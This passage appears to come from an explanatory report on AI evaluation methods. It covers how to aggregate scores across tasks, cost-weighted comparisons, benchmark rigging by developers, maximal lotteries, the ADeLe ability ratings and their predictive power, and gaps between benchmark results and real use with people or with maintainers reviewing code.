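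This is convincing evidence of what is possible, since the app really was on sale, but very weak evidence of how often such an agent would succeed. One success in one attempt is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 5%. The team had also held two rehearsals to fix faults in the set-up, though neither went as far as submission. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that a single demonstration is weak evidence of how a typical attempt would go, and that these evaluations can't be used to rank agents, because results may vary more between runs than between systems. They recommend reporting the cost, every human intervention and, where possible, the success rate over many attempts. They also want evaluators to state in advance what a success would show and to publish the full records. Their survey of earlier open-world evaluations found that the only accounts often came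 from the people who ran the evaluations.

### When the best case is a sales technique

A developer can also use best-case results to make an ordinary product look exceptional without falsifying anything. Suppose two systems are equally good, and their developers compare them on ten benchmarks where luck alone decides the winner. Each system has about a 95% chance of leading on at least three of the ten. Either developer can then publish a chart of three benchmarks that its product won. Running each benchmark five times and reporting the best run would widen the apparent lead.

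A buyer can't detect this from the published scores. It has to ask how many tasks and runs the developer tried, whether the developer chose the reported ones before seeing the results, and what happened on the others. Tests for dangerous abilities also select the best result, but their evaluators want to know the upper limit and say so. The insurer needs to know how the system ordinarily performs, because its customers won't get five attempts with an expert choosing the best reply.

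If the insurer reruns the developer's three chosen benchmarks with new items, the part of the lead that came from luck will disappear. The rest will remain, because the product really is better at some tasks. System A would score about 96% on routine questions however many times the insurer repeated the demonstration, and it would still mishandle 40% of urgent messages.

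## How should results on several tasks be combined into one judgement?

The insurer has three success rates for each system and can deploy only one system. A scores higher on routine questions and billing disputes, and B scores higher on urgent messages, so the choice depends on how the insurer combines the scores. The scores must be commensurable for the insurer to use any method that takes their size into account.

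### Putting scores on a common scale

Success rates share a scale, but the insurer may also measure speed. Suppose A clears 4,000 messages an hour and B clears 4,400. If the insurer added these figures directly to the success rates, speed would dominate the total, so it has to normalise both measures first. Hernández-Orallo admits that a suitable normalised measure isn't always easy to choose.

One method rescales each measure by its range:

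$$R' = \frac{R - R_{low}}{R_{high} - R_{low}}$$

The result depends on the limits. If speed runs from 0 to 5,000, B has the higher mean of accuracy and speed, 0.887 to A's 0.867. If it runs from 0 to 20,000, A leads by 0.567 to 0.557. If the limits are the lowest and highest observed scores and there are only two systems, the better system on each measure gets 1 and the other gets 0, however small the gap.

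Another method subtracts a baseline. On a test with four answer options, random guessing scores about 25%, so an evaluator can subtract 25 points from the raw score and divide by the remaining 75. A raw score of 40% becomes 20%. This treats a rise from 25% to 40% on this test as equal to a rise from 0 to 20% on a test where guessing scores 0, which may or may not be reasonable.

Evaluators can also divide each score by human performance on the same task. If the insurer's staff handle 75% of urgent messages well, A reaches 80% of the human level on them and B 113%. These ratios depend on which people the evaluator measured, and averaging them assumes that matching people is equally valuable on every task. One task can still swamp the others. A system that plays one video game 50 times as well as people and nine others half as well averages 5.45 times the human level.

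### Five rules, three winners

Even with a common scale, reasonable rules can disagree. Here are invented scores for three systems on five tasks, with the best result under each rule in bold:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 96 | 50 | 40 |
| Task 2 | 92 | 55 | 45 |
| Task 3 | 30 | 70 | 65 |
| Task 4 | 25 | 70 | 60 |
| Task 5 | 57 | 50 | 70 |
| Arithmetic mean | **60.0** | 59.0 | 56.0 |
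| Geometric mean | 51.9 | **58.3** | 54.7 |
| Median | 57 | 55 | **60** |
| Average rank (1 is best) | 2.0 | **1.8** | 2.2 |
| Mean win rate | 50% | **60%** | 40% |

X has the highest arithmetic mean because its large leads on two tasks outweigh its failures on two others. Ranking X first is right if a point is worth the same on every task.

The geometric mean multiplies the five scores and takes the fifth root, so very low scores lower the result more. It makes sense if the tasks are successive stages of one job. If the scores are success rates and the stages are independent, the product is the chance that the whole job succeeds, which is 6.7% for Y and 3.8% for X. Changing the units of one task, for instance from seconds to minutes, doesn't change how the models rank. But a single score of zero makes the geometric mean zero.

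The median does not depend on how high or low the extreme scores are. Z ranks first by this measure because its middle score is the highest, although it comes last on tasks 1 and 2.

Average rank uses only the order of the systems on each task. The mean win rate is the share of the other systems that a system beats, averaged over tasks. Without ties, the two rules always order the systems the same way, because with n systems the mean win rate is (n − average rank)/(n − 1). Both can combine measures on different scales, such as accuracy and speed, but they count a one-point lead the same as a fifty-point lead.

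Combining ranks instead of scores can also make a benchmark harder to rig. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a developer can raise a model's score on any task to 100% by training on the test items, and counts how many tasks the developer would need to cheat on to reach first place. On the 57 subjects of MMLU, the median model needed 16 subjects under the arithmetic mean, 23 under the median and 44.5 under the mean win rate. On 24 reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, it needed 13, 12 and 22. Large gains on a few tasks can make up a deficit in the mean, but the win rate on one task can't exceed 100%, however large the gain in score. The difference was less clear for models already near the top. On MMLU, 14% of models could reach first place by cheating on at most five subjects under the mean, compared with 5% under the mean win rate,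 but these shares are very uncertain because there were only 22 models.

### What the theory of voting says about ranks

When only X and Y are compared, X wins on three of the five tasks, so its win rate is 60% and Y's is 40%. Adding Z puts Y ahead, 60% to 50%, although neither X nor Y has changed. This happens because Z beats X on three tasks but beats Y on only one.

This also happens with real models. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) ranked 15 language models on high-school world history by their average rank for accuracy, speed and length of output. Claude 3 Opus came third. They then added Llama 2, which came last overall but was faster than Claude. Claude fell to fifth, behind GPT-3.5. They found such reversals in 44 of the 57 MMLU subjects.

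An evaluator could instead compare systems two at a time and prefer the one that wins on more tasks. The result for X and Y then can't depend on Z. But in the table, X beats Y on three tasks, Y beats Z on four, and Z beats X on three, so there is no overall winner. A search through combinations of models and metrics found similar cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule based only on rankings avoids all such trouble. In his theorem, voters rank candidates. For a benchmark, the tasks or metrics are the voters and the systems are the candidates. With at least two voters and three candidates, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

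- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- It produces a complete ranking without cycles.
- It puts one candidate above another whenever every voter does.
- It doesn't always follow the same voter.
- Its order for any two candidates depends only on how the voters rank those two.

Average rank violates the last condition, and pairwise majority can produce cycles. *Metritocracy* (2025) cites Zhang and Hardt's version of the theorem for benchmarks, which shows a trade-off between having diverse tasks and keeping the ranking insensitive to irrelevant changes.

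*Beyond Arrow* recommends dropping the first condition, since real metrics don't produce every possible combination of rankings. With an odd number of metrics, cycles can't occur if the models can be placed on a line, say from small to large, so that each metric's ranking peaks at one point and falls on either side of it. In practice, cycles were fairly uncommon. Across small sets of models and metrics on MMLU, pairwise majority gave a consistent ranking in 94% of cases, compared with 67% for random rankings. The figure fell to 81% with one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics. When there is a cycle, an evaluator can check whether one model still beats every other. If none does, the evaluator can keep the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it, then choose from that group by whatever matters most.

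Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to rules that use the size of the scores. X's mean of 60 and Y's mean of 59 stay the same whichever other models are compared. According to Gordienko and colleagues, Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, which has been in maintenance mode since June 2026, first used the mean win rate because its tests had different metrics. Its 2025 ranking of capabilities used mean scores, partly because win rates depend on which models are in the comparison. The usefulness of a mean depends on the common scale used for the scores, and a business can often use money.

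### Weighting errors by what they cost

Suppose an error costs the insurer €1 on a routine question, €5 on a billing dispute and €100 on an urgent message. The expected cost per message is the sum, over the three classes, of the share of traffic times the error rate times the cost of an error:

- System A: 0.80 × 0.04 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.10 × 5 + 0.05 × 0.40 × 100 = €2.11
- System B: 0.80 × 0.10 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.12 × 5 + 0.05 × 0.15 × 100 = €0.92

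Over 10,000 messages, A's errors cost about €21,100 and B's €9,200, even though A makes 385 fewer of them.

The €100 is a guess, so the insurer should check how much the choice between A and B depends on it. If an urgent error costs c, A costs 0.107 + 0.02c per message and B costs 0.17 + 0.0075c. These are equal at c = €5.04, so B is cheaper unless an urgent error costs hardly more than a billing error. The insurer therefore doesn't need to know whether the true figure is €50 or €500. If the cost varies from case to case, only its mean matters to an insurer that can absorb the variation. For example, if an urgent error usually costs nothing but leads to a €100,000 claim once in a thousand times, its mean cost is still €100.

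Costs also change how many urgent messages the insurer should test. With ten in the sample, the uncertainty in A's success rate on urgent messages alone produces a standard error of about 77 cents in A's cost per message. To estimate that cost as precisely as possible with 200 messages, the insurer should make about 173 of them urgent, compared with 22 to estimate A's average success rate.

Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, extend this approach to other costs. For each query, they add the price of running the system, the delay multiplied by a price per second, and, if the answer is wrong, a *price of error*, which is the most the deployer would pay to avoid one mistake. They can also add a term for queries that the system declines to answer. By this method, if the delays are equal, the insurer should prefer B unless B costs at least €1.19 more per message to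 run.

They applied the method to six models of the time on 500 difficult mathematics questions. The models trained to reason at length cost 10 to 100 times as much per question but made far fewer mistakes. According to the paper's abstract, they were more economical once a mistake cost more than $0.01, while the paper's comparison of group averages gives a threshold of $0.20. Both figures are far below the cost of most professional errors. Zellinger and Thomson conclude that companies automating meaningful work should typically use the most powerful model available. This is sensible when the stronger model is more accurate on the company's own tasks, which a mathematics test can't establish.

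The cost of an error is often hard to estimate. For medical diagnosis, Zellinger and Thomson assume an average malpractice cost of about $500,000. They estimate that one diagnosis in 100 is wrong, that one in 100,000 leads to a lawsuit, and that two thirds of lawsuits involve a genuine error. So about one error in 1,500 leads to a lawsuit, and an error costs $500,000/1,500, or roughly $333. But this is only the cost to the doctor, and it leaves out harm to patients who never sue. An insurer that counts only its own losses would likewise ignore a customer who misses an operation and doesn't complain, so it has to decide whose losses to include before it estimates them.

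### Weighting items by the incentives they create

The insurer's weights affect only its own choice between finished systems. The weights in a public benchmark also influence which systems developers build next, because developers will work on whatever raises the score. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) works out which weights would make developers' efforts most useful to society.

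Take a benchmark with one item. The developer can raise the expected score by a, at a cost of a²/(2x), where a larger x means that the item is easier to improve. The score also has random noise with variance s. If the designer gives the item a weight v, the developer chooses a to maximise

$$va - \frac{a^2}{2x} - \frac{r}{2}v^2 s$$

where r measures how much the developer dislikes risk. The best choice is a = xv. Society values each point of improvement at w, so the designer chooses v to maximise the value of the improvement minus the costs of effort and risk:

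$$wxv - \frac{xv^2}{2} - \frac{r s v^2}{2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad v^* = \frac{xw}{x + rs}$$

Suppose two items are equally valuable (w = 1) and r = 1. An item that is easy to improve and has little noise (x = 4, s = 1) gets a weight of 0.8, while one that is hard to improve and noisy (x = 1, s = 4) gets 0.2. A plain average would weight them equally. Without noise, each item's weight would be w, so in this model ease of improvement affects the weight only because an uncertain reward discourages effort.

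Real benchmarks have many items, and the same training can improve several of them. The general formula is

$$v^* = (M + r\Sigma)^{-1} M w$$

where the matrix M records how effort on one item carries over to others, Σ records the noise, and w is now a list of values, one per item.

Haupt and colleagues estimated value, improvability and noise for OLMES, a standard collection of multiple-choice tests that includes MMLU. For value, they used a survey in which 1,500 workers said which of their tasks they wanted AI to automate and where they wanted people to stay involved. A language model matched each test item to five kinds of work activity, and people checked its labels. For improvability, they compared versions of a 4-billion-parameter model that had received different amounts of training, and assigned a dollar cost to each kind of training. For noise, they compared runs of a 410-million-parameter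 model that differed only in their random starting conditions.

Only 6% of the weighted matches between test items and work activities went to activities where workers favoured both automation and AI assistance, and more than a quarter went to activities where they wanted little AI involvement. In a sample of 317 items, for each of the 52 mathematics items, at least one general-knowledge item scored higher on both measures of value. Training on worked examples was the cheapest way to improve performance on about half of all items. For 14%, more of the initial training on raw text was cheapest, and improving performance on these items cost a median of 29 times as much as for the first group. HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible ending to a passage, was about three times as noisy as MMLU after adjusting for difficulty.

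Haupt and colleagues rank items on each ingredient separately and don't calculate a final set of weights, so nobody knows how much their formula would change an OLMES ranking. The result on mathematics also depends heavily on measuring value by workers' preferences. They acknowledge that better mathematical reasoning could help science or engineering in ways the survey doesn't cover. Both models are also far smaller than current commercial ones, and improvements that are easy to make in a small model may not be easy in a large one.

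How much the score on an item could be improved does not matter to the insurer when choosing between A and B, because both systems already exist. It would matter if a large buyer published its test and renewed its contract each year based on the scores. Suppliers would then train for the test, and the buyer would have reason to give noisy items less weight than their importance alone suggests.

### Spreading the work over several systems

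A buyer can also use more than one system. The *maximal lottery*, a rule from voting theory, gives each system a share of the work such that no rival would beat the mixture more than half the time. For X, Y and Z above, with each task counted as one vote, the shares are 60%, 20% and 20%. Duplicating a system only splits its share among the copies, so a developer can't change the result by entering near-identical models.

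Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, point out that such a mixture can suit users overall and still serve one group badly. Their *robust lottery* protects the worst-served group. For each group k, let the margin M⁽ᵏ⁾ᵢⱼ be the share of comparisons in which users preferred model i to model j, minus the share in which they preferred j. The strictest version chooses the shares p that maximise

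$$\min_{k}\ \min_{q}\ p^{\top} M^{(k)} q$$

which is the margin in the least favourable group against the strongest rival mixture q.

Their toy example has three models and two groups of users, and every preference is 80% to 20%. English speakers prefer model 1 to both others and model 2 to model 3. Spanish speakers prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1. If everyone gets model 1, it wins only 20% of the time against model 3 among Spanish speakers. Splitting the work equally between the three models guarantees a win rate of at least 30% in both groups against any rival. The robust lottery uses model 1 for two thirds of the work and model 2 for the rest, which raises the guarantee to 40%. Including model 2 helps because it usually beats model 3 among Spanish speakers, while model 1 usually loses to it.

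Khalaf and colleagues tested the lotteries on votes from LMArena, a website where people compare two models' answers to their own prompts. They grouped 37,109 votes from 2025 by the language of the prompt, which was English for about 71% of the votes and Polish, Russian or Chinese for the rest. The ordinary maximal lottery gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a 100% share. In an earlier draft by Khalaf, Calmon and colleagues, the robust lottery gave 36.3% to Gemini 2.5 Pro, 29.7% to DeepSeek R1, 27.4% to an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick and 6.7% to Claude Opus 4.

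On votes held back from the calculation, the robust lottery raised the win rate in the worst-served language and lowered it modestly in the best-served ones. The difference between win rates on the original and held-back votes also shrank, from about 6 points to 2. HUMAINE, a dataset that records voters' ethnic group, showed a similar pattern. But some of the differences between languages are based on very little data. English speakers preferred Opus 4 to Gemini 2.0 Flash while the other three groups preferred Flash, but this comparison had only 86 votes, five of them from Chinese prompts.

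A random mixture is also a crude way to help a group that the deployer can identify. A company that knows the language of a prompt can choose a model for that language. In the toy example, it could give English speakers model 1 and split Spanish speakers' work equally among all three models, which guarantees 50% in both groups instead of 40%. A random mixture is more useful when the deployer can't tell the groups apart or has to offer everyone the same service.

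The insurer could likewise send urgent messages to B and everything else to A. The combined success rate would be 94.6%, higher than either system's, and errors would cost €0.86 per message. But if the sorting software wrongly sends more than about 5% of urgent messages to A, using B for everything is cheaper.

### Average, worst case or minimum standard?

The average works best when errors are numerous, small and reversible. A customer who gets the wrong form can write again, and ten such errors are about ten times as bad as one, so a gain on one kind of message makes up for a loss on another. If errors differ in cost but the insurer can put a price on each, weighting the average by cost still lets gains offset losses.

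The worst case suits a deployer that doesn't know its task mix, because the average can never fall below the score in the weakest class, whatever mix of messages arrives. Hernández-Orallo adds that worst-case performance is harder to inflate by doing well on many easy problems. The worst case also suits a deployer that can't tolerate failure in one class, provided that class has the lowest score. But it ignores the scores in the other classes. A system that scored 86% in all three classes would beat B in the worst case, yet it would mishandle 1,400 messages in 10,000, compared with B's 1,055.

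Khalaf and colleagues also offer a compromise for when the mix is only partly known. They let a share ρ of the weight move between groups and judge each lottery by its worst result. For the insurer, the most damaging change is a shift from routine to urgent messages. A's guaranteed average is then 93.3 − 36ρ and B's is 89.45 − 5ρ, so B has the better guarantee if more than about 12% of the traffic could shift. Urgent messages would then make up about 17% of the traffic, which is the same tipping point as before.

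A *minimum standard* combines the two concerns. The insurer sets a required success rate for each class, rejects any system that falls short, and picks the remaining system with the best average or the lowest cost. If it requires 80% on urgent messages, A fails and the insurer picks B. If it requires only 60%, both pass and it picks A for its higher average. This rule is probably the easiest to explain to a regulator or a board, and it prevents good answers about forms from making up for dangerous ones.

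The drawback of a minimum standard of 80% is that it rejects a system scoring 79%, however well that system does on other tasks, and gives a system scoring 95% no more credit than one scoring 81%. The insurer therefore needs a reason for choosing 80%, such as what its staff achieve now or what the law requires. It also has to allow for sampling error. B's true rate of 85% is above the standard, but the insurer would need to test B on about 200 urgent messages before a typical 95% confidence interval lay entirely above 80%. If it requires such an interval but tests on fewer messages, it will often reject a system that meets the standard.

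### Should evaluators report one number at all?

Every rule so far discards information that another buyer might need. The insurer for chronically ill customers has a different task mix and perhaps higher costs, so it can't use the first insurer's single score. If it has the success rate in each class, the number of items and the uncertainty, it can quickly apply its own weights. Anyone who publishes results for strangers therefore has a strong reason to report the full profile. A published ranking can also show uncertainty. Arena, the leaderboard whose votes Khalaf and colleagues used, now gives each model's rank along with the best and worst rank it could have within the margins of error.

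A profile is enough to choose between two systems when one is at least as good as the other on everything and better on something. Neither A nor B meets that condition. Similarly, Zellinger and Thomson point out that a chart of the best available trade-offs between accuracy and price isn't enough to choose between a cheap, error-prone model and an expensive, accurate one.

Somebody still has to choose a model, and that choice implies weights for the tasks even if nobody writes them down. Suppose the insurer's manager compares the three pairs of success rates and picks A to keep the cost of errors down. If the other two errors cost €1 and €5, the manager is treating an urgent error as costing less than about €5. A colleague who sees that figure can dispute it much more easily than a general impression that A looked better.

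## How far do test results carry over to work that was not tested?

System A answers 93.3% of the insurer's messages well. Using this average as a forecast assigns every message the same 93.3% chance of a good answer, whether the customer wants a form or is asking about tonight's operation. The forecast can be exactly right about 10,000 messages overall and still not help decide which of them a person should check.

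Researchers use the *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well a forecast separates successes from failures. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast probability than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Using a single average as the forecast for every message produces only ties, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. The insurer can do better by using the success rate of each message's task class. Out of 10,000 messages, A succeeds on 7,680 of 8,000 routine questions, 1,350 of 1,500 billing disputes and 300 of 500 urgent messages. A random success then has a higher forecast than a random failure 47% of the time and the same forecast 44% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.69.

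A forecast also needs good *calibration*, meaning that a model should succeed on about 90% of the messages given a 90% forecast. The usual measure, *expected calibration error*, sorts forecasts into bands and averages the gap between the forecast and the actual success rate. A's average success rate, used as the forecast for every message, is perfectly calibrated as long as the task mix stays the same. It would be about 10 points too high for the insurer with chronically ill customers, where A succeeds on 83.4% of messages.

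### Rating what each item demands

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) try to predict whether a model will succeed on each item, including items from kinds of work it has not been tested on. *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026. The work is a large-scale attempt at ability-oriented evaluation, which co-author Hernández-Orallo had proposed about a decade earlier.

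*ADeLe v1.0*, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, starts with 18 rubrics, each of which rates how much an item demands of one thing, from 0 (none) to 5 or more. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension, picking out relevant information and modelling other people's minds. Five cover knowledge, with levels that run roughly from elementary school to graduate study. The last two are *atypicality* (how unusual the item is) and *volume*, which is defined by the logarithm of the time a competent person would need. Each extra level is meant to cut the share of people who could answer by a factor of about ten. A nineteenth number, *unguessability*, is the chance that a guess would be wrong, for example 75% on a question with four options.

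A request for a form would presumably score low on everything. A question about cover for tonight's operation might score 3 or 4 on both picking out relevant information and applied knowledge (which includes medicine and law), but 0 on spatial reasoning.

Rating thousands of items by hand would be slow, so GPT-4o rated them, taking one rubric and one item at a time and reasoning step by step before giving a level. It produced 289,944 ratings of 16,108 items. To check these ratings, five of the co-authors rated a sample of 50 items per rubric and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. Agreement between GPT-4o and the human consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 conventionally counts as good. The human raters had helped to develop the method, so outsiders might agree less with GPT-4o. The choice of rating model seems to matter little. In the supplement to the *Nature* version,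 Zhou and colleagues report nearly the same predictive results with ratings from DeepSeek-V3, and somewhat worse ones with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

### From ratings to abilities and predictions

The next step is to plot a model's success rate against the demand level, one dimension at a time. Items usually demand several things at once, so the method keeps an item at level 3 of, say, natural-science knowledge only if none of its other ratings exceeds 3. It then fits a falling S-shaped curve:

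$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,k(d - a)}}$$

Here d is the demand level, k is the steepness of the curve, and a is the level at which the model succeeds half the time, called its *ability* on the dimension. (Strictly, the ability is the area under the curve, which is almost equal to a when the curve starts near 100%.) Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural-science knowledge, so it should answer most level-3 questions and fewer than half of level-5 ones.

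The model averaged 62% on the 3,785 items used for that estimate. Zhou and colleagues point out that copying the level-5 items 500 times would push the average below 40% but leave the ability estimate at 4.3. Adding other models to the study wouldn't change the ability estimate either, whereas scores in item response theory usually depend on which other systems took the test.

The team fits the curves with one invented data point, which assumes that success falls to zero at level 20 and gets half the total weight. This assumption matters most for the strongest models. Ability values above 5 depend heavily on it because they lie beyond the hardest level that the rubrics distinguish.

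Comparing a model's abilities with an item's demands can explain a failure. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four dimensions and an item demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model probably failed because its second ability was too low. The main predictions, however, come from a *random forest*, a program that combines many decision trees, and don't use the ability profiles. Each model has its own forest, which learns from the 19 numbers for each item and a record of whether the model got it right. Popular accounts of the method tend to blur this distinction. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, for instance, describes the predictions as a comparison of the model's profile with the task's demands. The supplement does test a simple formula that makes such a comparison, and its AUROC was 0.76, against 0.84 for the trained forests on familiar tasks.

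### How good are the predictions?

The study covered 15 language models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. The items came from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, including law school admission tests, chemistry problems, medical calculations and olympiad mathematics. In the easiest test, the forest predicted new items from tasks it had already seen. In a harder one, the team held back whole tasks, and in the hardest, whole benchmarks. These are some of the AUROCs in the preprint:

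| Model | Items answered correctly | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71% | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 68% | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 77% | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| OpenAI o1 | 84% | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 75% | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| **Average of all 15, weighted by accuracy** | | **0.84** | **0.81** | **0.75** |

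The *Nature* version has nearly the same averages, 0.838, 0.811 and 0.747. (Two table captions in its supplement appear to swap the labels for new tasks and new benchmarks.) Calibration was good throughout, with an average error of about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks.

Suppose that a system fails on a tenth of its messages, and the insurer sends staff the tenth that the forecasts rate least likely to succeed. If the forecasts for successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width, forecasts with an AUROC of 0.84 would catch about 45% of the failures and those with an AUROC of 0.75 about 32%, compared with 10% for choosing messages at random. The forecasts would therefore help the insurer decide where to put staff, but most failures would still reach customers.

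Microsoft gives a higher figure, about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. This appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC on familiar tasks, which is not a percentage of correct predictions. Accuracy would also be a poor measure here, because someone who always predicted success for o1 would be right 84% of the time without identifying any of its failures.

The demand ratings show their clearest advantage on unfamiliar work. On familiar tasks, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to predict success from each question's text did as well as the forest, with an AUROC of 0.84. On new benchmarks, its AUROC fell to 0.69. A third predictor, which used a numerical summary of the words in each question, fell from 0.81 to 0.48, slightly worse than chance. It had presumably learned which words went with hard questions in the old benchmarks, and those associations didn't hold in the new ones.

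A much simpler method also carries over well. For the *Nature* version, the team asked GPT-4o to rate how difficult each question seemed, from 1 to 5, and trained a random forest on that rating alone. Its AUROC was 0.73 on familiar tasks and 0.70 on both new tasks and new benchmarks. On new benchmarks, this was about four fifths of the full method's improvement over chance. For the two largest DeepSeek models, the single rating scored slightly higher than all 19 numbers did in the preprint (0.703 against 0.691, and 0.710 against 0.703).

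Other tests in the supplement also suggest that prediction needs fewer than 19 numbers. Using only six of the numbers gave an AUROC of 0.742 on new benchmarks, nearly the same as using all 19, although the team chose the six by their importance in the same data. Atypicality, volume and unguessability gave 0.74 on familiar tasks without any rating of reasoning or knowledge, so much of these benchmarks' predictability comes from how long, unusual or guessable their questions are. The full set is more useful for explaining a failure, because the insurer can't tell from a difficulty rating of 4 whether to add medical information or shorten its instructions.

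### Benchmarks that measure something else

The ratings also help explain why results on one test often fail to carry over to another test with the same label. Zhou and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 14B, which scored 61.8% on the easy half of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, and 13.3% on the hard half. Someone could cite the first score as evidence that the model can reason, or the second as evidence that it can't. More items in the hard half demand level 4 on the reasoning dimensions, which is close to this model's limit, so a modest rise in demand produces a large fall in the score. A much stronger or much weaker model might have dropped by less than 10 points.

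Some tests are hard for reasons other than the ability they are advertised as measuring. RIMO, another set of olympiad problems, has one version that asks for a number and one that asks for a proof. The RIMO paper attributes the lower scores on the proof version to weak mathematical reasoning. However, the proof version is rated only moderately higher in reasoning demands and more noticeably higher in comprehension and written expression, and the two versions are also graded differently. An insurer that reads "strong reasoning" in a sales brochure should therefore ask which test the supplier used and look at some of its questions.

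The ADeLe Team measured this mismatch for 14 of the benchmarks. SciBench had the highest validity, at 40%, and nine had 0%, including the law school test and a set of medical calculations. These figures are consistent with dividing the number of dimensions that a benchmark both claims to measure and does measure by the number that it either claims to measure or does measure.

Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study’s model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) is too sweeping in its conclusion that current benchmarks "do not measure what they claim to measure". A benchmark can score 0% in the study because its items are all about equally demanding on the dimension it claims to measure, so it can't separate stronger models from weaker ones there. Those items may still require plenty of reasoning. The result also depends on how the team translated each benchmark's stated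 aim into its own 18 dimensions. A deployer may also want a test that mixes abilities. The insurer's billing disputes require reading, arithmetic and knowledge of the policy at once, so a test of only one would resemble the job less.

### Stronger models and messier work

The models in the study, including GPT-4o and o1 from 2024, are now old, and the ADeLe Team acknowledges that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since the preprint. The results for reasoning models such as o1, which write out a chain of thought before answering, are the most relevant to current systems and the least encouraging. o1's AUROC was 0.10 lower on new benchmarks than on new tasks, while GPT-4o's was only 0.03 lower.

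Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of very hard items. A predictor learns from a model's failures, and o1 failed on only 16% of the items. A current model would presumably fail on far fewer, leaving the predictor little to learn from. Zhou and colleagues propose splitting the top category into levels 5 to 10 and adding harder questions. That may help with stronger models, but nobody has yet shown that it restores the AUROC on new benchmarks.

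*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, a post from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, extends the method published in *Nature*. It uses ability profiles for 21 models and finds that the best models have passed level 5 on every dimension. The post charts progress but does not test predictions. It lists several weaknesses, including the lack of items above level 5 and the absence of Anthropic's Claude models.

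Its most interesting criticism is that the method estimates each ability almost independently of the others. For example, a model with an ability of 6 in formal sciences and 1 in natural sciences will probably fail a question that demands 4 in formal sciences and 3 in natural sciences, because its natural science ability is too low. But formal science is the question's highest demand, so the failure counts against the model's formal science estimate and doesn't enter its natural science estimate. This is a problem for anyone who uses the profiles as explanations, but it does less harm to the predictions, because the random forest uses all the ratings together.

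For a deployer, the choice of items is a bigger limitation. The items are text questions with one correct answer, and the models had no tools. An agent may fail a question with low ratings on every dimension because its harness mishandles a database query. None of the 18 dimensions describes the harness, although Ndzomga found that an unfamiliar harness makes scores harder to predict.

The team also removed about 27% of its original 21,996 items, either because GPT-4o rated them as clearly ambiguous, subjective or wrongly answered, or because two automatic graders disagreed about GPT-4o's answer. This is sensible for measuring abilities, since a wrong answer key would add noise. But the insurer can't remove its confusing messages, and those may be the ones it most needs predictions for. The AUROCs for real correspondence could well be lower.

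### The same model with real users

Even a perfect forecast of which questions a model will answer correctly would not account for the person asking them. *AI evaluation with humans* argues for measuring how well people and AI perform together, and an experiment in medicine shows how much difference this can make.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations, drawn from ten scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to say what might be wrong and choose a response, on a scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, assigned at random, while a control group used whatever source they would normally use at home.

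Given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

The scenarios and models were the same in both conditions, so the gap must come from the conversation. Participants often left out symptoms that the written scenario included. Models also often mentioned a relevant medical condition that the participant then failed to pick out from the other suggestions. Giving the models more medical knowledge would not have fixed either problem.

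The same two failures could occur with the insurer's urgent messages. A claims expert writing a test item will probably include the policy type and the time of the operation, but a frightened customer may leave out both. If the reply lists three possible exclusions, the customer may act on the wrong one. The insurer also can't safely rely on a second model to play the customer, because Bean and colleagues found that simulated patients did not predict the failures they saw with people.

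The experiment is only a partial guide to real use. The participants were healthy and worked from a description, and someone in pain might report symptoms more or less fully. The models were from 2024, and a newer one that asked better follow-up questions could close part of the gap. The size of the gap in 2026 is therefore uncertain, and a benchmark that supplies all the facts in the question can't measure it.

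### The same output with a stricter judge

In software, a large gap can appear even when the user and the input stay the same. SWE-bench Verified, the set of software repairs discussed earlier, counts a repair as successful if it passes the project's automated tests. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked four maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project, to review 296 repairs that AI agents had made to three of the benchmark's projects.

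Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the repairs that passed the automated tests. Some broke other parts of the code or didn't properly fix the problem, and others fell short of the project's standards for code quality. Maintainers can be strict with human work too, so METR had them review the original human repairs and adjusted for how often they rejected those.

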